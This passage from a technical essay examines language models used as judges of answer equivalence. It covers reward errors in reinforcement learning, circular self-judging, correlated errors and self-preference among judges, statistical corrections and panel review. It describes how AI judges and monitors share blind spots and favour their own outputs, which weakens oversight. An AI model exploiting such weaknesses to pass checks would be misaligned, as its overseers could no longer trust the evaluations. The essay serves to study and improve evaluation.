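Lee and colleagues also tested the same 4B model as a judge, and it accepted only 18.3% of the SciQ answers that matched a randomly swapped reference. Saparina and Lapata's references come from passages, so they should conflict less often with what the judge expects. But a small judge can evidently reject a correct match either because the wording is unfamiliar or because the fact is unexpected.

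### Equivalence as a reward signal

In reinforcement learning, a wrong verdict changes the model as well as its score. Saparina and Lapata trained theirs with DAPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. In its basic form, a response gets a reward $R_i$ of 1 if it is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise. Leaving aside a penalty for very long responses, the training signal for response $i$ is

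$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

A positive value makes the response more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. If all the responses get the same reward, the algorithm has nothing to compare and skips the prompt.

Suppose a model gives 16 responses and all of them are correct. With a perfect judge, the algorithm skips the prompt. But if the judge wrongly rejects one response because of its unusual wording, the mean score is 15/16 and the standard deviation is 0.242. The 15 accepted responses each get a signal of +0.26 and the rejected one gets −3.87, so training pushes strongly against a correct answer. If all 16 responses are wrong and the judge accepts one, that response gets +3.87, and training pushes strongly toward a wrong answer.

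Random errors of this kind may average out over a long training run, but consistent ones won't. A judge that regularly rejects unusual wordings would train the model to copy the style of the references. A judge that overrides the references with its own knowledge would reward the model for agreeing with the judge, even when the developer had supplied newer facts.

The compute needed for a language model judge matters more in training than in a final test. Saparina and Lapata sampled 16 responses per question, each with up to five answers. Comparing all of these with two references could take 160 verdicts per question in a single training step. For questions about passages, they therefore used word overlap as the reward, despite its known faults, and used the language model judge only for evaluation.

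This worked better than the "Poland" example might suggest. According to the language model judge, the trained model covered every reference answer on 61.0% of ambiguous questions, compared with 20.3% for a model trained to imitate reference answers. The improvement therefore extended beyond the word-overlap score used in training, although the judge was the same 4B model that training had started from. But only 53.5% of the trained model's answers to those questions matched a reference. For ambiguous questions, the reward counted how many references the model covered and didn't penalize extra answers, so it did little to discourage doubtful ones.

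For database questions, a program computed the reward instead of a language model. It ran the model's query and the reference query, and gave full credit if they returned the same result. This is fast and objective, but it only tests equivalence on one database. For example, the budget in a request for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" could apply to both genres or only to thrillers. If every horror film in the database had that budget, queries for the two readings would return the same films, and the program would treat them as equivalent.

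Equivalence verdicts can also decide which examples a model learns from. To build training data, Yu and colleagues had one model write a question and answer from part of a scientific paper, then had two others answer the question without seeing the first answer. They kept the example only if both new answers were consistent with the original. Wrongly treating equivalent answers as different only discards a usable example, but treating different answers as equivalent can let a wrong answer into the training data. In an audit of 500 of the examples they kept, 96.2% had correct answers. If that sample is representative, roughly 1,200 of the 30,780 examples have wrong answers.

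## When one model settles what another model meant

Yu and colleagues' filter for training examples required three models to agree, so it can't catch an answer that all three get wrong in the same way. Some of the wrong answers that passed may be shared mistakes, and others may have passed because of a wrong verdict about which answers agreed.

A check is circular if the cause of a mistake also makes the check more likely to miss it. When language models judge equivalence, this can happen in four ways:

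- A model judges its own answers.
- The same model, or two similar ones, group the answers for an uncertainty score and also grade the answers used to test that score.
- Researchers validate a judge with the help of another language model.
- The judge and the model it judges learned from much the same data, so they have the same blind spots.

### A model that judges its own answers

Suppose a model treats George Eliot and George Sand as the same novelist. Asked 16 times who wrote *Middlemarch*, it answers "George Eliot" eight times and "George Sand" eight times. If the same model groups the answers, it will probably put all 16 in one cluster, giving a semantic entropy of 0. A judge that distinguishes the two novelists would form two equal clusters, giving an entropy of 0.693.

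Matta and colleagues used this arrangement in their main experiments, where a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters both wrote 16 answers per question and grouped them. In the grouping prompt, they instructed the judge not to recompute or verify the answer. This should discourage the model from grouping answers by what it thinks is true, but it can't remove a belief that two names refer to the same person.

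One of their tests compares a model's confidence on a two-step question, such as where the author of *Middlemarch* was born, with its confidence on the second step alone, where George Eliot was born. Getting the whole question right requires getting the second step right, so confidence in the whole should never be higher, but it was on 31.0% of questions. To rule out a biased judge, they repeated the test on other models with the same Qwen judge. The five models with results had rates between 14.3% and 40.0%, so the model that judged its own answers doesn't stand out. But the reported margins of error imply only about 14 to 40 questions per model, and the comparison can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes on every model's answers.

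A model can also check itself by trying again. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's written reasoning three quarters of the way through, had the model finish it again, and checked whether it reached the same answer. On a set of olympiad-level science problems, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 66.0% of its correct answers and 22.3% of its wrong ones. Correct answers came back more often in all 20 combinations of model and test, so a model's agreement with itself is some evidence that its answer is correct. It is far from proof, because GPT-OSS-120B also reproduced 61.7% of its wrong answers on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems.

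This signal depends on who judges whether the old and new answers match. Iwase and colleagues use a language model. Suppose the judge wrongly accepted 10% of mismatches, whatever the first answer was. The science rates would become 69.4% and 30.1%, and the gap would shrink only from 43.7 to 39.3 points. If the judge instead accepted 30% of mismatches after a wrong first answer and none after a correct one, the gap would fall to 20.4 points. A judge that shares the model's confusions is more likely to err in the second way, because those confusions produce wrong answers.

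### Language models that group the answers and grade them

For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to group the samples by meaning and GPT-4 to grade the model's main answer. These are different models from one developer, but their tasks are nearly the same, since GPT-4 was also prompted to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

Take the drug question from earlier, where the correct answer is KRAS G12C. The model gives "G12C" five times and "G12D" five times, and its main answer is "G12D". The table has the four possible outcomes:

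| Grouping | Grading | Result | Apparent verdict on semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the names apart | Marks G12D wrong | High uncertainty, wrong answer | It worked |
| Merges the names | Marks G12D wrong | Low uncertainty, wrong answer | It failed |
| Keeps the names apart | Accepts G12D | High uncertainty, "correct" answer | It failed |
| Merges the names | Accepts G12D | Low uncertainty, "correct" answer | It worked |

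In the last row, the grading mistake hides the grouping mistake. If GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tend to overlook the same one-letter differences, this case will occur more often than it would with unrelated judges, and semantic entropy will look better than it is.

How a pipeline groups answers can affect their grades even if the grader only matches words. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, the program takes the most confident cluster, draws up to four answers from it at random, and marks the model correct if any of them matches the reference. This makes grading less sensitive to odd wordings. But suppose the reference is "G12C" and the entailment model wrongly merges five "G12C" answers with five "G12D" answers. The entropy falls to 0, and four random draws will include a "G12C" 98% of the time, so the model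 will almost always be marked correct.

With this procedure, discrete semantic entropy for a Qwen2.5 model had AUROCs of 0.853, 0.769 and 0.780 on three question sets. When the program graded a separately generated answer, the AUROCs were 0.849, 0.758 and 0.707. The paper attributes the improvement to choosing the final answer and measuring uncertainty from the same clusters. False merges could also explain some of the improvement, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

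The same paper also tried DeBERTa, its grouping model, as the grader. DeBERTa agreed with the usual word-matching rules on 91% of answers to trivia questions. Using it in both roles is much safer if the other 9% are spread evenly over certain and uncertain answers than if most of them are answers that DeBERTa has also grouped wrongly.

### Random errors and shared errors

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out what grading mistakes do to AUROC. Let $A$ be the true AUROC, which perfect grading would give. Let $a$ be the share of answers graded right that really are right, and $b$ the share of answers graded wrong that really are wrong. AUROC compares an answer graded right with one graded wrong. If the grader's mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty score once we know whether an answer is right,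 there are three possibilities:

- Both grades are correct, and the score puts the pair in the expected order with probability $A$.
- Both grades are mistaken, so the pair is really the other way round and the probability is $1-A$.
- One grade is mistaken, so both answers are really right or both really wrong, and the order is a coin toss.

Adding these up gives the measured AUROC:

$$\hat A=abA+(1-a)(1-b)(1-A)+\tfrac12\bigl[a(1-b)+(1-a)b\bigr]$$

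which simplifies to

$$\hat A-\tfrac12=(a+b-1)\left(A-\tfrac12\right)$$

Independent mistakes therefore shrink every AUROC's distance from 0.5 by the same factor. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9, a method with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to have one of 0.74, and a method with 0.70 appears to have 0.66. The better method still scores higher, as it will on average whenever $a+b$ is above 1.

The factor also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a grader misgrades 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If half of the model's answers are right, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9. If 90% are right, $a$ rises to 0.99 but $b$ falls to 0.5, because half of the answers graded wrong are actually right. The method with a true AUROC of 0.80 now has a measured AUROC of only 0.65. An uncertainty method can therefore seem to get worse on a better model only because the grades have become less informative.

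If the grader's mistakes are related to the uncertainty score, the ranking of methods can change too. Santilli and colleagues call this *mutual bias*, an error source shared by an uncertainty method and the correctness function used to evaluate it. Here are six invented answers, with a grader that fails long answers and passes short ones:

| Answer | Really right? | Words | Rank under method B (1 = most certain) | Grade |
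|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 2 | Yes | 4 | 4 | Right |
| 3 | Yes | 14 | 2 | Wrong |
| 4 | No | 2 | 3 | Right |
| 5 | No | 9 | 5 | Wrong |
| 6 | No | 10 | 6 | Wrong |

Method A simply treats longer answers as more uncertain. The grader makes two mistakes, on answers 3 and 4. The AUROCs are:

| Method | Perfect grading | One right and one wrong answer misgraded at random (average) | Grading that favors short answers |
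|---|---|---|---|
| A, answer length | 0.44 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

The last two columns have the same number of mistakes. Random mistakes make method B look weaker but leave it ahead. When the mistakes correlate with length, a method that is worse than guessing gets a perfect score.

### Length bias in practice

Santilli and colleagues then looked for this effect in real evaluations. They had four models with about seven billion parameters (Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral) answer questions from four datasets, using a single sentence for each answer. They computed eight uncertainty scores and tested them with seven correctness functions, including word overlap, embedding similarity and language model judges. Changing only the correctness function changed which uncertainty methods ranked highest.

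Length was a major cause. Longer answers have lower probabilities, so methods that use those probabilities tend to rate them as more uncertain. ROUGE-L F1, a common word-overlap score, also penalizes long answers, because most of their words aren't in a short reference. A long correct answer can therefore be rated uncertain and graded wrong, which counts as a success for the method even though the answer was right.

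As a test, the researchers added baselines that used only the answer's length. These were competitive with real uncertainty methods under the word-overlap and embedding functions but came last under the language model judges.

To find out which correctness functions to trust, four people checked each of 450 answers, 150 from each of three question sets. Their instructions were to ignore their own knowledge and decide only whether the answer meant the same as the reference. The two judges that agreed best with them were Qwen2.5 72B, using the grading prompt from Farquhar and colleagues, and AlignScore, a much smaller model trained to compare texts. Neither was biased toward short answers. Next came a version of ROUGE-L that checks only whether the answer contains the reference's words, but a model can exploit it by listing several answers. Some of the other functions agreed with people no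 more than chance would predict, because their cut-offs gave nearly every answer the same grade.

Santilli and colleagues recommend using language models as judges where possible, after checking them against human labels on each new task. They also warn against using the same model as the grader and as part of the uncertainty method, because its errors in the two roles would probably correlate and could inflate the method's score. They expect the damage to be limited because such errors are rare.

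A rough calculation supports both points. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.97, about 6% of the pairs that AUROC compares include a misgraded answer. With independent mistakes, a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear as 0.78. If every affected pair instead counted in the method's favor, and the other pairs still scored 0.80, it would appear as 0.81. That difference of 0.03 is too small to make a useless method look good, but it's larger than the differences Raveendran and colleagues found between their method and semantic entropy.

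Two of the study's uncertainty methods are more closely linked to the grader. They are *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal state and predict whether its answer is right. One was trained on labels assigned by Qwen2.5 72B, the other on word-overlap labels. A probe can learn the consistent mistakes in its training labels, and if the same judge then grades the test, those mistakes count as successes. The probes were among the methods whose relative performance changed most with the correctness function.

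The human check can't show whether the recommended judge treats other model families differently, because all 450 answers came from Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model from the judge's own family. AlignScore, which builds on a different developer's model, agreed with people about as well, so family resemblance can't be the main reason the judge agreed with them. But Lee and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 72B tends to override a wrong reference, which a check of ordinary answers would hardly reveal.

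### The 94% audit

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification* reports 94% accuracy for its DeBERTa clusters, based on an audit of 100 random questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered ten times each. Claude 4.5 checked whether each cluster held only equivalent answers and whether different clusters had different meanings, and people then reviewed its assessments.

This is mildly circular, since people made the final decisions and Claude wasn't judging its own answers. But the reviewers started from Claude's labels, so if Claude missed a wrong merge of two obscure names, a reviewer who saw its approval could easily miss it too. The paper reports only the final accuracy, so we can't tell how often the reviewers overruled Claude. Overrulings would have been some evidence that they were checking independently.

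If the 94% is the share of questions with a fully correct grouping, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 97%. Getting the whole grouping right would also be a stricter standard than the 92.7% accuracy per pair that Kuhn and colleagues reported. To get nine comparisons all right 94% of the time, a judge with independent errors would need to be 99.3% accurate on each one.

Matta and colleagues later cited the 94% figure as evidence that clustering by language models is highly reliable, which the audit didn't test. They acknowledge that their Qwen judge could split or merge answers wrongly, but give 94% as the accuracy found in audits of "LLM-judge clustering pipelines". The judge in the audit was an entailment model, and the prompted language model, Claude, was an auditor.

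Their Qwen judge may be just as good, and they exclude refusals, which caused most of DeBERTa's errors. But accuracy doesn't carry over from one kind of judge to another. In McCabe and colleagues' comparison, for example, a prompted GPT-4o-mini wrongly judged more matching answers to be different than an entailment model did.

### Shared blind spots and self-preference

Using a different model as the judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a way to measure how similar two models' mistakes are. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that their accuracies would predict. In simplified form, for models with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ on questions with $m$ options,

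$$e=p_1p_2+\frac{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}{m-1},\qquad \kappa=\frac{o-e}{1-e}$$

where $o$ is the observed agreement. (The full version uses the models' probabilities for the options instead of their single choices.) Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions should agree on 65% of them if their errors are unrelated. If they agree on 80%, the similarity is 0.42.

Goel and colleagues found that language model judges, when deciding whether answers were correct without seeing a reference, gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. An equivalence judge with a reference needs its own knowledge less, so the effect should be weaker there. It probably doesn't disappear, because many of Lee and colleagues' judges relied on their own knowledge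 even when they had a reference.

A later study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer had more similar errors, but so did pairs of large, accurate models from different developers.

Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5-14B made consistently. This is compatible with the 60% figure, which covers only multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong. Those questions offer few wrong answers, whereas in free text a second model may get the question right or give a different wrong answer. A second model therefore catches many consistent errors, though Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this protection could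 weaken as models improve.

Judges may also favor text they wrote themselves. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models compare news summaries. Models that were better at recognizing their own summaries also preferred them more strongly, and training a model to recognize its own text increased the preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, to test whether the preference was justified. It often was, because stronger models wrote better answers. But strong models were also especially likely to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong. Reasoning at length before judging reduced this problem.

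These studies asked which answer was better or whether one was correct, so it's less clear how self-preference would affect a verdict on whether two answers mean the same thing. In a test, a judge that favors its own style might accept its own paraphrases of the reference more readily than another model's, which would raise its own score. In clustering, all the answers usually come from one model, so there is no other model to put at a disadvantage, and shared confusions like the one about George Eliot seem the greater risk.

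### The judge problem

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the problem is more basic than the choice of judge. They say most uncertainty methods for language models amount to clustering, which measures how consistent a model's answers are with one another, not whether they are true. They also describe a "judge problem": nobody can observe how uncertain a model should be about a question, so researchers check uncertainty scores against correctness instead. For open-ended answers, assessing correctness requires a judge, often another language model with errors of its own. Chen and colleagues compare this to calibrating a spring scale with a rubber band.

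They also found that different methods flag different questions. On a set of science questions, they took the 10% that each method rated most uncertain, then divided the number flagged by both methods by the number flagged by either. For semantic entropy and the model's own probability that its answer is true, the result was 0.080, compared with about 0.053 for two random selections. For semantic entropy and the eigenvalue count, which also measures how answers group by meaning, it was only 0.134. The methods may measure different kinds of uncertainty, but agreement between them can't serve as the missing standard.

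In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that attempts to define sameness of meaning are circular. One test counts two expressions as synonymous if swapping them never changes whether a sentence is true. In ordinary factual sentences, "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" pass this test because all creatures with hearts also have kidneys, yet they differ in meaning. To exclude such pairs, we'd have to require that the swap be *necessarily* safe, and Quine thought that explaining this kind of necessity requires the notion of meaning we were trying to define. Two-way entailment has a similar difficulty, because a reader who knows biology would infer each description from the other. If Quine is right, no independent definition can settle every disputed verdict, but it doesn't follow that verdicts are arbitrary. H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson replied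 in 1956 that people largely agree about which new expressions mean the same, which would be hard to explain if there were no distinction to agree about. An equivalence judge also has a narrower task than defining synonymy. It only has to decide whether two texts give the same answer to a particular question, and people can agree on that without a theory of meaning.

One reply to the judge problem is that comparing two answers is easier than producing one. This holds for paraphrases but not for unfamiliar names or facts, where gaps in a judge's knowledge matter most. Matching "It was George Eliot" to the reference "George Eliot" doesn't require knowing who wrote *Middlemarch*. AlignScore is good evidence that such comparisons are easier. It builds on RoBERTa, a small model that isn't designed to write answers, yet it was one of the two judges that agreed best with people in Santilli and colleagues'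 study. Matching "George Eliot" to "Mary Ann Evans", however, requires knowing that the second was her real name, and in Chejarla's audit most of the clearly wrong merges involved distinct short names.

Another reply is that uncertainty should measure what a model believes, whether or not it's true. If a model firmly believes something false, its measured confidence should be high. Chen and colleagues accept that such a measure is useful for research, but object that a safeguard doesn't protect anybody if it reports high confidence in a false answer. They add that researchers already evaluate uncertainty scores by whether the scores predict errors.

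The belief view also changes which equivalence verdicts are correct. If a model treats George Eliot and George Sand as one person, its 16 answers express a single belief whichever name they use, and the judge should merge them. But to catch errors, the judge should keep answers with different names apart, and a pipeline can't do both with one set of clusters.

The share of matching answers is a doubtful measure even of belief. Matta and colleagues point out that it assumes what they call sampling faithfulness, meaning that a model gives each answer at a rate that matches its confidence in that answer. When their Qwen model was more confident in its answer to a whole question than in its answer to the easier second step, either its beliefs were inconsistent or its samples didn't reflect them. The share also changes with the sampling temperature. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification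 in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* reports that the average gap between a Qwen2.5 model's confidence and its accuracy on one question set was 0.487 at the standard temperature and 0.155 at a temperature fitted to questions with known answers. Because the fitting relied on those answers, the smaller gap doesn't show which temperature reflects what the model believes.

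The best-supported reply to this circularity is that people can check a sample of the verdicts. Santilli and colleagues compared several widely used correctness functions with 450 human-checked answers and found them unreliable. The comparison also helped identify length as a cause, even though nobody could observe the models' "true" uncertainty. People disagree about some pairs, but they agree often enough on short factual answers to expose errors of that size.

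A spot check can still miss the errors that matter most. If an error shared by the judge and the model affects 2% of the accepted answers, a random check of 100 has a 13% chance of including none of the affected answers. A reviewer who sees the judge's verdict first may also overlook some of the errors in the sample. And because Santilli and colleagues told people to rely on the reference, their check could show whether a judge followed the reference but not whether the reference was true.

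## Checking and correcting equivalence verdicts

A few hundred human-labelled pairs can show how often a judge is wrong and in which direction. That is enough to correct an overall figure, such as the share of a model's answers that match their references, but not to settle every disputed verdict.

### Correcting the total

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of equivalent pairs that it accepts, and its *specificity* is the share of different pairs that it rejects. Low sensitivity means false splits and low specificity means false merges. Once people have labelled a sample, an operator can estimate both rates and correct the share of all pairs that the judge accepted:

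$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{observed rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. If a judge accepts 80% of pairs and has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, the corrected rate is 0.70/0.85, or 82.4%.

Out of 1,000 pairs, about 824 are then equivalent. The judge accepts roughly 782 of those and wrongly accepts 18 others, for a total of 800. It also wrongly rejects 41. The formula recovers the number of equivalent pairs without identifying any of these 59 mistakes. It gives any single rejection about a 21% chance of being wrong. It therefore can't correct the semantic entropy of one question, which depends on which answers went into which cluster.

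The two rates must also be measured on the same kind of question as the new pairs. If the labelled pairs were easy trivia but the new ones are full of similar drug names, specificity on the new pairs might be 0.60. The true rate would then be 72.7%, and correcting 80% to 82.4% would have moved the estimate further from it.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the formula to language model judges and add a confidence interval. Write $p$ for the observed rate among $n$ pairs, $\theta$ for the corrected rate, and $q_1$ and $q_0$ for sensitivity and specificity, estimated from $m_1$ equivalent and $m_0$ different pairs. The variance is approximately

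$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

With 1,000 judged pairs and 100 labelled pairs of each kind, their version of this interval runs from about 78% to 89% in the example above. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from 77.5% to 82.5%, which is much too narrow.

A test of the method used Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better response. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction reduced the bias in the win rates of all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

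An operator could also skip the judge and use the human labels directly. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the formula implies that both must exceed about 85% for the judge to reduce the variance, even with unlimited judged pairs. None of the seven judges that Lee, Zeng and colleagues tried on Chatbot Arena was good enough to do this. The judge in the 80% example would roughly halve the variance. Matching short answers is easier than predicting which response people prefer, so equivalence judges may often be good enough.

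### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* doesn't need separate error rates. It takes the judge's average over all pairs and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled ones:

$$\hat\theta=\hat p-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j-Y_j)$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of pairs that the judge accepts, and $m$ is the number of labelled pairs. $\hat Y_j$ is 1 if the judge accepts labelled pair $j$, and $Y_j$ is 1 if people do. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of 10,000 pairs. In a random sample of 200, people accept 165 and the judge accepts 160. The judge's acceptance rate in the sample is 2.5 points lower than people's, so we add 2.5 points to 80% and estimate 82.5%.

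Chen, Lu and colleagues prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that with large samples this estimate has a lower variance than the sensitivity and specificity correction. A refinement called PPI++ gives a worse judge less weight, so with a useless judge the estimate relies on the human labels alone.

Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled pairs to contain a similar share of equivalent pairs to the rest. An operator might instead label equal numbers of equivalent and different pairs, to learn about both kinds of error. The judge from the first example would call 52.5% of that sample equivalent, when the true share is 50%. Prediction-powered inference would subtract the extra 2.5 points from the raw 80%, giving 77.5%, which is further from the true 82.4%. The older formula would still give 82.4%, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity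 haven't changed. Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer it for this reason, and their simulations show the same effect.

But those two rates can change from one model to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge the answers of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU-Pro. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points:

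| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Corrected with one set of error rates for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| PPI++ with separate labels for each model | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The correction divides by this number, so a small value turns any mismatch in the error rates into a large error in the result. Even in mathematics, where the difference between the two models' values could have been due to chance, using the same error rates for both made a near tie look like a clear win for Qwen. PPI++ did better but still overstated Gemma's lead in biology by ten points.

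A value of 0.09 would be surprising for a judge that could see the correct answer, so most equivalence judges should have milder problems. But a judge that rejects unusual wordings, as Saparina and Lapata's did, will still have different error rates for different models. An operator who compares models therefore needs labels for each one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues also suggest separate error rates for answers that differ in features such as length.

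### Computing equivalence

Some answers can be compared without a judge. Two multiple-choice answers match if they select the same option. Two formulas match if a computer algebra program can reduce their difference to zero, as it can with $(x+1)^2$ and $x^2+2x+1$.

In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025), Till, Smeaton and colleagues used only questions of this kind. They pooled the answers of several models, grouped them by rule and computed semantic entropy over the pool. Among 586 teams of strong, evenly matched models, the pooled score had a higher AUROC than the best member's own score in 92% of cases, though the average gain was small, at 1.8%. A lenient language model judge can't account for the gain, because a program grouped the answers.

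Computed equivalence still depends on conventions. The formulas $(x^2-1)/(x-1)$ and $x+1$ are equal everywhere except at $x=1$, where the first is undefined, and someone has to decide whether that matters. A tester can run two computer programs on the same inputs, but identical outputs don't prove equivalence, just as they don't for Saparina and Lapata's database queries. Two sorting programs might agree on a thousand lists and differ on an empty one. More tests reduce the risk of missing a difference, but no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs.

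Explanations, summaries, medical advice and names with several forms fall outside the methods that work without a judge. Till and colleagues left out open-ended answers for convenience and note that another language model could compare them, but that model would then be a judge. An operator can reduce the number of such answers by asking for a date or a number instead of a sentence, or by having a model extract the value first, as Ren and colleagues did for MASK. Extraction can also go wrong, and changing the format can change the task. A model that sometimes answers KRAS G12C and sometimes KRAS G12D in free text may answer differently when both appear in a list of options.

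### Several judges, then a person

If an operator has to use a judge, they can use several and have people check the pairs the judges disagree on. This saves the most work when the judges make different mistakes, so that at least one gives a different verdict whenever another is wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested that assumption on entailment, the relation behind the two-way test. Nine language models from seven families labelled 1,000 of the MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI, and any disagreement with the majority of the 100 annotators counted as an error. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, their votes contain about as much information as

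$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation and lowered the figure for the nine to 1.9.

All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on about 29 of them, or 9.1%. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such pairs. On the other 681 pairs, the majority vote was wrong about 251 times. If people had reviewed all of these disputed pairs, 68% of the total, and settled each correctly, they would have fixed 90% of the panel's errors but missed the 29 or so that were unanimous.

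A panel should disagree much less often about short factual answers than about these contentious pairs. And in some of the "errors", a large minority of people sided with the models.

Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as similar among models from different companies as among three of Google's Gemini models.

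Adding weaker judges made the panel more independent, because the errors of small open models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. Five small models and six leading ones together were equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.9 for the six alone. The majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second, harder dataset, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% to 68.0%. For escalation, the extra independence may matter more than a point or two of accuracy, because a weak judge's objection can send a shared mistake to a person, though it will also send many correct verdicts.

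Running one judge several times is no substitute for a panel. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had Llama 3 8B score the quality of 300 responses three times each. The model gave 97.3% of them the same score all three times, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average of nine people's scores. The nine people had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another. Llama 3 8B is a small, old model, but a stronger judge could repeat its mistakes just as consistently.

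Human review of disagreements can also show which judge to trust. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) proposes accepting a judge's confident verdicts and escalating the rest. Its judge, JEV, disagreed with GPT-6 on 69 items from one benchmark, and the human verdict favored GPT-6 on 57 of them and JEV on one.

Reviewers should also get a random sample of the pairs on which the judges agree, since the judges can share a wrong verdict and a review of disputed pairs alone would miss it. The sample also helps the operator estimate each judge's error rate. Disputed pairs are unusually hard, so an estimate based only on them would overstate how often the judge is wrong.

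### Reporting a range

People won't settle every pair of answers either, especially if the right verdict depends on what the user needs. In those cases, an operator can compute the uncertainty score under each plausible grouping and report the lowest and highest values.

Suppose a model answers the question about BSkyB's digital launch ten times, giving "1998" four times, "1 October 1998" three times and "1 November 1998" three times.

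| Grouping | Cluster sizes | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the year matters | 10 | 0 |
| The day matters, and "1998" counts as a short form of one of the dates | 7 and 3 | 0.611 |
| Strict two-way entailment | 4, 3 and 3 | 1.089 |

The score ranges from 0 to 1.09 depending on how the answers are grouped. With a warning threshold of 0.5, the system should let the answer through for someone who needs only the year and withhold it from someone who needs the day, but an operator who saw a single score would not see that choice. If the model had instead answered "1998" nine times and "2001" once, all three groupings would give 0.325, and the operator could act on the score without knowing how precise a date the user needed.

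A simple policy is to accept an answer if the whole range is below the threshold, withhold it if the whole range is above, and otherwise ask the user how precise the answer has to be. This adds little computation, because the samples stay the same. With ten answers, a program can store the verdicts on all 45 pairs and reuse them to try different orders and similarity thresholds. It needs new verdicts only if the rule or the judge changes.

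Someone still has to decide which groupings are plausible. If every possible grouping counted, the range for ten answers would always be 0 to 2.303, which is useless. The range is also not a confidence interval, because the probability of each grouping is unknown. Several judges who make the same mistake would produce a narrow range around a wrong score.

There is better evidence that ranges are needed than that they help. Chen, Da and colleagues list the number of samples, the entailment threshold, the temperature and the prompt among the choices that change uncertainty scores. They also show that the ranking of uncertainty methods changes with the cut-off for a correct answer. A paper that compares methods could therefore report each method's AUROC under several groupings and cut-offs, and claim that one method is better only if it scores higher under all of them.

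### What to disclose

Readers can't check or repeat any of this unless they know how the verdicts came about. Here is what a report should include, with invented examples:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Judge | Model name and version, temperature 0, one run per pair |
| Prompt | Full text, including whether the judge reads the question |
| Rule | Each answer must entail the other; refusals form their own cluster |
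| Threshold | Withhold answers above 0.5, a value chosen on 300 questions that aren't in the test |
| Who wrote them | Hospital pharmacists wrote the rule for drug names; the developer wrote the prompt and chose the threshold |
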